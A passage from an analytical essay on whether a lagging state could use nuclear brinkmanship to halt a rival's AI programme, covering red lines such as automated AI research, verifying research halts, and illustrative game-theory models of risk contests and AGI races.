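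Espionage might reveal more about a rival's AI progress than news reports do. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most labs remarkably lax, and China may know far more about American models than it admits. But Beijing could not show stolen evidence to Washington without revealing how it got it, and China's leaders might not trust the evidence enough to start a nuclear crisis.

| Possible milestone | Position in late 2026 | What an outsider can check |
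|---|---|---|
| Size of a data centre | About 1.1 million H100 equivalents at the largest site | Buildings and cooling, but not what the chips are doing |
| Training compute | Companies seldom publish it | An upper limit, worked out from the chips available |
| Time horizon | Up to 27 hours for public models | Released models only |
| Share of AI research led by AI | 26 per cent at Anthropic in August | What the company publishes, plus whatever spies can find |

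### Drawing a line

Even a government with perfect information would have to decide how much progress was too much. Delaney sees no definite point at which an AI project becomes dangerous enough to justify an attack. He thinks even automated research that keeps speeding up, which seems the natural threshold, would arrive gradually. The United States could add computing power and enlarge its training runs so slowly that no single month stood out.

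Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does have a red line at fully automated research, which they call an intelligence recursion. On Anthropic's figures, the company had clearly not crossed that line in August, because none of its measured work was fully autonomous. But by October, AI may already have been responsible for most of a doubling in the company's pace. METR had objected in its earlier review that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate a great deal before AI fully automated it. A state that waited for full automation before acting might find its rival too far ahead.

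A crisis triggered by a recursion might also run out of time. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, suggested that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years in most projections, and that states could agree on earlier lines if the recursion proved too late. An earlier line would leave more time for a crisis to stop the rival, but the rival could then say more plausibly that it was doing nothing dangerous.

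Their other defence is that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has published exactly what a jet or drone must do before NATO shoots it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if its aircraft faced no risk of being shot down.

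These examples show that vagueness can discourage a rival from doing something new, because a rival that is unsure where the line is can keep well back from it. But if an AI company is already automating its research, its government has to know how much of the work must stop, and "less than you are doing now" is too vague to turn into an order. The two examples also involve events that everyone would notice, such as a blackout, whereas AI could start to lead half of a company's research without even the staff agreeing that it had happened. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work, and they expect governments to clarify the rest through talks or, if those fail, through early, limited escalation.

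Raising the shared risk of war has one advantage here over threatening to launch. A threat to launch has to be tied to a milestone worth going to war over, but a state can raise shared risk by degrees. Beijing could send a few extra submarines to sea when it thought AI led half of American research and more when it thought the share had reached three-quarters, like Schelling's row of trip wires. A misreading of American progress would then add a small danger instead of causing a catastrophe. But Washington could accept each small increase in danger in exchange for the next small advance, as Western governments did when they sent Ukraine one new weapon after another.

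Misreadings would probably be common. Arnold warns that a state may miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary activity for one. For example, the United States could see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that it was racing ahead. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any given year that a rival is secretly running an intelligence recursion. If the lagging state's analysts would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one, an alarm would have only a 32 per cent chance of being right.

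Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. That is a fair defence of their proposal, since they also want inspections and regular talks to improve visibility. It is less useful to a state considering brinkmanship, because if the alarm is false, the leading state has nothing to stop and may be unable to prove it.

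### No forces meet at a data centre

In Cuba and Berlin, American and Soviet soldiers and sailors met at the places their governments were arguing over, so the dispute kept creating chances for something to go wrong.

An American company training a model in Tennessee does not bring anyone's forces closer together. If the lagging state wants its rival to fear an accident, it must create that risk by other means, such as putting its missile forces on alert or sending its submarines and aircraft closer to American ones in the western Pacific.

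This lets the lagging state pick a place where its own forces are strong, which the Soviet Union could not do in the Caribbean. China would rather confront the US Navy near its own coast than US forces near Tennessee. The danger would still be real, since a collision between two aircraft could escalate regardless of why they were there.

But the rival may not connect the nuclear danger with AI, just as Soviet leaders could not connect the American alert of 1973 with Brezhnev's letter. Chinese and American forces already operate close together near Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI. Washington could easily mistake a more aggressive Chinese patrol there for pressure over Taiwan and respond by reinforcing the island. Beijing could say publicly that the patrol was tied to AI, but it would then have made an open nuclear threat over a commercial technology, and Washington would find it harder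 to back down without humiliation.

The lagging state can also end imported risk quickly and on its own, because it creates nearly all of it, and its rival can see this. It can return its submarines to port and its missile launchers to their garages while the rival's AI programme continues unchanged. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not end the danger over Cuba that easily.

That brings back only part of the problem with deliberate threats. Beijing would have to choose each day to keep its forces on alert, but a choice to accept a small risk for one more day is far easier to believe than a choice to launch. In Powell's models, too, either side can end the danger at any moment by giving way, and the more resolute side can still win. Being able to end the alert therefore does not make Beijing's threat empty. It does give Washington a reason to wait, because Washington can hope that Beijing will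 lose its nerve first and knows that nothing on the ground will stop Beijing from backing down.

The nuclear alert would also have to be controlled loosely enough to be dangerous, so Beijing would be accepting a real chance of destruction because of a forecast about AI.

A lagging state could bring rival forces into contact by cutting off AI's supplies. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a Chinese blockade that stopped their export would put warships in each other's way over something American AI companies need. This would resemble the blockade of Cuba more closely than any missile alert could. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could interrupt the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But chips already in American data centres would keep running, so the blockade would limit growth without stopping research. And since China claims Taiwan as its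 territory, American leaders would have good reason to think that China's real aim was the island and that giving up AI research would not end the blockade.

### Stopping, and being seen to stop

Delaney points out that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, and a foreign government might doubt that Washington could control them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis published by Lawfare. The episode removes much of that doubt, at least for one company and its products.

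Anyone with an account could also confirm that Anthropic had obeyed. A customer in Singapore, or a diplomat posing as one, only had to try the models to find that they were unavailable. If Anthropic had secretly kept selling them, thousands of people would have known. Compliance with a demand to halt deployment (the release of a model to customers) is therefore fairly easy to check.

Customers cannot verify a research halt, because a company could withdraw a model from sale and go on using it internally to write its successor's code. Anthropic reports that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent between February and August, even though the withdrawal fell within that period. The lagging state mainly fears this internal work. Taking products off the market might even help a leading state that was short of computing power, because chips that had served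 customers could be used for research.

Inspectors would have to look at how people and machines spent their time. Anthropic needed thousands of internal records to produce its estimate. Its AI agents made more than a billion decisions in August, so an inspector would learn very little from counting researchers. Inspectors would also have to visit every leading company, because Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, and halting one would have left the other free to continue.

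There are some grounds for optimism, since several planned or proposed arrangements would let the lagging state make a much more specific demand if they were already running when a crisis began. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic expects the figures in its published index to shift if one happens, so the index might one day help to show compliance. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a shared cap on development. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest devices that confirm where chips are, and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

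METR's experience at Anthropic suggests how far they would have to go. The company invited the evaluators in but still blacked out most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lagging state is one of those developers, so the records that would best prove to Beijing that American research had stopped would also help Chinese companies catch up. Arnold makes the same complaint about spying, which can serve equally well to monitor a rival and to copy it. METR added that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

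The leading state must also believe that the pressure will end once it complies. Delaney adds that without reliable checks, each side would be tempted to secretly break an agreement before the other did, and that a halt in research is easy to reverse because the researchers keep what they have learned.

Beijing could instead demand something it can see from orbit, such as the closure of Colossus 2. A data centre without power gives off no heat, and satellites would probably detect a restart. But the closure would also cut off the businesses and the public that depend on the site, which would be a major sacrifice for Washington. The company could also move its most important research to smaller sites, so Beijing still could not confirm that the research had stopped.

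## A worked example of a risk contest over an AI programme

Suppose the United States could halt its AI research and China could confirm the halt. China would then only have to make continuing the research look more dangerous than the United States would accept. How hard that is depends heavily on how much of the research remains to be done, as the following example shows.

In this example, an American programme is 26 weeks from fully automated AI research. China puts its missile forces on alert, sends extra submarines to sea and promises to reverse both steps once the work stops. While the alert lasts, the hazard rate is 0.5 per cent a week. China gives up when the programme reaches full automation, because it can then no longer prevent what it fears. All payoffs, probabilities and dates are illustrative, not estimates for a real government.

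The assumption that China gives up at the milestone favours the United States. If China's arsenal still worked at that point, China could prolong the alert, and the United States would have to expect more danger.

### How the time left changes the decision

The United States has the payoffs used earlier to illustrate Powell's formula: 100 for finishing, 40 for stopping and −1,100 for nuclear war, so its critical risk is 5 per cent. If it expects the alert to last until the milestone, its choice depends on how many weeks are left.

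| Weeks left (illustrative) | Shared risk before the milestone | Average value of carrying on | Value of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 12.2% | −47 | 40 | Stop |
| 20 | 9.5% | −14 | 40 | Stop |
| 11 | 5.4% | 36 | 40 | Stop |
| 10 | 4.9% | 41 | 40 | Carry on |
| 4 | 2.0% | 76 | 40 | Carry on |

An alert that would stop the programme in January would fail in June, even though neither government cares more or less about the outcome.

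China could make up for a late start with a more dangerous alert. With 26 weeks left before the milestone, a hazard of 0.2 per cent a week is enough to make the United States stop. With four weeks left, the hazard must be about 1.3 per cent a week, and with one week left, more than 5 per cent. In Nalebuff's contest, which had no fixed end, a faster-growing danger only made both sides quit sooner. A milestone changes this because the remaining research takes the same number of weeks however dangerous they are.

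The United States might also doubt that the alert would last. With 26 weeks of research left, the United States could continue for four weeks, then stop if nothing had changed. This would be worth the danger if it saw at least a 38 per cent chance of the contest ending in its favour by then, either because China stood down or because the research finished early.

Talks could also help the United States. If China suspended the alert for 16 weeks of negotiation while the research continued, the United States would have ten weeks of work left when the contest resumed, and no reason to stop. China would have to insist on a pause in the research before it agreed to talk.

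### Acting early on weak evidence

Now suppose China fears subjugation. It values a halt at 100, American domination at −500 and nuclear war at −1,100, so its critical risk is 600/1,200, or 50 per cent. It would keep up the alert for up to 138 weeks if it were sure of winning at the end.

China therefore has good reason to start early, but that is when it knows least about how close the milestone is. Suppose its analysts raise an alarm that has a 32 per cent chance of being right, as in the earlier example of a secret intelligence recursion. If the alarm is false, letting the American programme continue is worth 80 to China. Its critical risk is then about 17 per cent, still above the 12 per cent risk it would face over 26 weeks. If China waited until it was 90 per cent sure, its critical risk would rise to 45 per cent, but by then the United States might be four weeks from finishing and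 no longer willing to stop.

So a badly frightened government could sensibly start a nuclear crisis over an alarm that was probably false. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the dangers of the AGI race come largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. She suggests that faster development could improve stability. In this example, faster development would shorten the time in which China's pressure can work, but also give China less time to find out whether the alarm was real.

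This result depends heavily on the assumption that China values second place at −500. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves open whether an early lead in AGI would bring lasting economic dominance or only temporary gains. If China expected temporary gains and valued second place at 22, its critical risk would be 6.5 per cent, and it would not hold out for 26 weeks.

### When the leader is just as afraid

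American leaders might believe that if they stopped, China would overtake them and dominate the United States. Stopping would then be worth −500 to them as well, and their critical risk would also be 50 per cent. With 26 weeks left until the milestone, they would carry on, and both countries would face a 12 per cent chance of nuclear war. With two years left, they would still carry on, and the chance would be 41 per cent.

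To make such a leader stop with 26 weeks left, China would have to create a hazard of about 2.6 per cent a week. Over those 26 weeks, the total risk to both countries would be 50 per cent, which is the most China would accept even if victory were certain. Any risk high enough to make the United States stop would therefore also make China stand down.

If China knew all this, it would not start an alert, because the alert would achieve nothing. But it might hope that the American critical risk was still 5 per cent. It would then be willing to begin a 26-week alert, and see it through, if it saw at least an 11 per cent chance that the United States would give way at once. For a one-week trial, a chance of half a per cent would be enough. The same would be true of each following week, so China could keep going with very little hope of success until the programme finished or war broke out.

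### A leader that speeds up

With 26 weeks of work left, the United States could also get out of the contest by finishing sooner. Doubling its pace would cut the time to 13 weeks and the shared risk to 6.3 per cent, still slightly more than a leader with a critical risk of 5 per cent would accept. Tripling the pace would cut the risk to about 4.3 per cent, and the leader would carry on.

Skipping safety tests may be the quickest way to speed up. Suppose that doing so would cut the work from 26 weeks to four but add some chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. A leader with a critical risk of 5 per cent would rush if the added chance were below about 3 per cent. A leader that feared domination would accept up to about a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe to finish in four weeks, because it would otherwise face a 12 per cent risk of war over 26 weeks.

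Without the alert, neither leader in this example would have any reason to skip the tests. China's attempt to stop a dangerous programme could therefore make it more dangerous, for China as well as for the United States.

### A halt with no end date

The value of stopping also depends on how long the halt lasts. If China asked only for a six-month pause, stopping might be worth 70 to the United States. Its critical risk would then be 2.5 per cent, and it would agree to stop even with only six weeks of work left. If China demanded a permanent halt, stopping might be worth −20, which would raise the critical risk to 10 per cent. The United States would then refuse once it was within 21 weeks of finishing.

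China could also never fully secure a permanent halt, because the United States could restart its research at any time. Suppose it did so once a year for ten years, and each time China needed a four-week alert to make it stop again. Each alert would carry a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, and the ten together would carry 18 per cent. Neither government would ever have to decide whether to accept the 18 per cent risk, because each decision would concern a single alert.

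China's leverage might not last ten years in any case. During a halt in research, American companies could keep building data centres, and researchers elsewhere could publish better methods. Work that would have taken 26 weeks before the halt might take ten weeks after it, and then a new alert would fail. To prevent this, China would also have to demand limits on chips and construction, which would make stopping even less attractive to the United States.

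### An arsenal that is losing its force

The example has so far kept the American payoff for nuclear war at −1,100. If AI improved missile defences or made Chinese launchers easier to find, the American critical risk would rise, as in Powell's work on missile defence, and the United States would be willing to continue to completion even when its programme was further from finishing.

| American payoff for nuclear war (illustrative) | Critical risk | The United States carries on if the milestone is within |
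|---|---|---|
| −1,100 | 5% | 10 weeks |
| −500 | 10% | 21 weeks |
| −200 | 20% | 44 weeks |

In the bottom row, China's alert fails even with 26 weeks left. If China expected its arsenal to weaken that much, it would have to act while the top row still applied, which would mean acting on even thinner evidence. If Fearon is right that a determined state can protect its arsenal from AI, the top row applies throughout and China doesn't have this reason to hurry.

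A weakening arsenal would also make the crisis more like Bell and Macdonald's firestorm type, and the United States might then fear a deliberate attack more than an accident.

### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

The threat of nuclear war can stop the United States in this example because stopping ends the danger. The dangers of AI itself may not work in the same way. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which two states decide whether to be the first to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and the first state wins a prize worth V. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe of size D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

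deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one a state prefers. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however large D is. But V must be greater than [I + (1 − π)D]/π for deploying to be better than a world in which nobody deploys. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because there each state deploys although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had.

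With illustrative values of I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 1,000, the states race to deploy once the prize is worth 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in its own right only above 262.5. If the prize is worth 100, deploying first yields −130 and following yields −200, so each state tries to be first. Doubling the size of the catastrophe raises the upper limit to 512.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, which widens the suicide region without making either state more careful.

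A state that trusts its own AI more than its rival's is under even greater pressure to deploy first. In this example, if it thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing.

All this follows from Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, and that waiting therefore protects nobody. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that holds back survives and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. That comparison is about a deliberate first strike, not two states competing in risk, but it explains why China's alert could give the leading state a reason to stop that the danger of AI does not. The leading state can escape the added nuclear risk by stopping, but stopping does not remove the AI risk if its rival carries on.

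A narrow escape would also affect the two kinds of danger differently. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because both states would revise D upwards and D would still cancel out. A near miss during a nuclear alert, however, could change the leader's mind. For example, if two aircraft collided and the United States doubled its estimate of the hazard to 1 per cent a week, it would continue only if it were within five weeks of the milestone, rather than ten.

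Tan's model also suggests that if the lagging state could see that its rival was about to win, it might instead deploy its own unfinished AI in self-defence. An article from the Lowy Institute describes the same temptation to launch an unsafe system simply to prevent the rival from deploying first. On Tan's account, better monitoring would calm the early part of the race but could set off a sprint at the end.

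Tan's main remedies are to penalise whoever deploys unsafe AI and to promise the loser a share of the prize. With the figures above, the loser's share would have to be about 49 per cent to delay deployment until it benefited the two states combined. A government that thought it was about to win would find that a lot to give away, and its rival might not believe the promise.

### When stopping is in a state's own interest

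Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states, while a winner that paused to make its AI safe has no such risk. A state can therefore reduce the shared danger through its own caution, which it cannot do in Tan's suicide region.

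The outcome depends on how bad losing control would be, which Roussel and colleagues measure against the value of winning safely. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is moderate. Under their formulas, each state would join a mutual pause if losing control was at least 0.76 times as bad as winning safely was good. It would pause while its rival raced only if losing control was at least about 2.2 times as bad. Between those figures, both would prefer to pause together, but each might race for fear that the other would.

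Suppose losing control is exactly as bad as winning is good, and the frontrunner's lead gives it a 73 per cent chance of winning when both states behave alike. The frontrunner then pauses even if the laggard races, because it has a good chance of winning without cutting corners. The laggard races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

This creates a difficulty for a lagging state that uses nuclear pressure to make the leader stop, because the lagging state may have more reason than the leader to continue. In the example, if China promised to halt its own research, stopping would be more valuable to the United States, which would then give way sooner. But the United States would have good reason to doubt that promise unless it could check it.

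Roussel and colleagues also model a pause that gives up less than the halt China wants. In their model, a state that pauses can still win the race safely, whereas a leader that stopped under nuclear threat might lose its lead for good. They treat the race as a single decision by two states that agree on how bad losing control would be. The 15 per cent figure draws on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and summits, mostly from 2023 and 2024, as evidence that governments' concern is growing. These show that people were worried, but not how much of a lead a government would give up.

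Their argument does suggest a safer way for China to get what it wants. Suppose the United States came to believe that finishing carried a 3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. It would then value finishing at 64 instead of 100, its critical risk would fall to about 2 per cent, and it would stop unless it was within four weeks of the milestone. Above 5 per cent, it would prefer to stop even without a nuclear alert. But this works only if stopping prevents the catastrophe. If the United States expected China to finish equally dangerous AI instead, it would be back in Tan's suicide region.

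In other models, the result also depends on whether states can still avoid the danger. Tan describes RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* as finding that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since RAND's model covers the choice before a race begins and Tan's covers a race already under way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

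None of these models includes a lagging state that deliberately raises the risk of nuclear war. Games with human players could help fill that gap, but RAND does not appear to have published any results from its Breakwater game (2026). Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on different exercises, in which a simulated national security adviser led participants through an AI crisis facing the United States. Such exercises can show how Americans might respond to pressure, but they are less informative about how long a Chinese government would keep applying it.

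### How a leader could blunt the pressure

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, AGI Rideout, that would make the United States less dependent on reaching AGI first. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster and keep options open whatever course AI takes.

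In the worked example, such measures would mainly change the value of stopping. If the United States were confident it could cope with coming second, and so valued stopping at 40 instead of −500, its critical risk would fall from 50 to 5 per cent. It would then have no reason to tolerate a 12 per cent risk of nuclear war, or to accept a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in order to finish quickly. It would also be easier to coerce, since a government that can accept stopping has less reason to resist. Resilience protects a leader well against sabotage, but hardening data centres does not prevent false alarms at missile bases.

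The same confidence on China's side would do more to prevent the contest from starting. If China could protect its arsenal and counter American AI-enabled weapons, it might value second place at 22, and it would not hold out for more than 13 weeks. But American preparations could have the opposite effect on China. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique of *Rideout*, objects that Beijing might take American hardening and resilience for preparations to break out and seize a monopoly.

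The United States could also reduce the hazard, because part of it comes from how the United States responds. It could leave its own forces at their normal readiness, keep ships and aircraft away from China's, and stay in constant contact with Beijing. If this halved the hazard to 0.25 per cent a week, the United States could carry on from 20 weeks away instead of ten. Below about 0.2 per cent, it could carry on from the full 26. Brezhnev did something similar in 1973 when he left the American alert unanswered. But China could react by making its own alert more dangerous, and a tired Chinese crew could still misread a radar screen.
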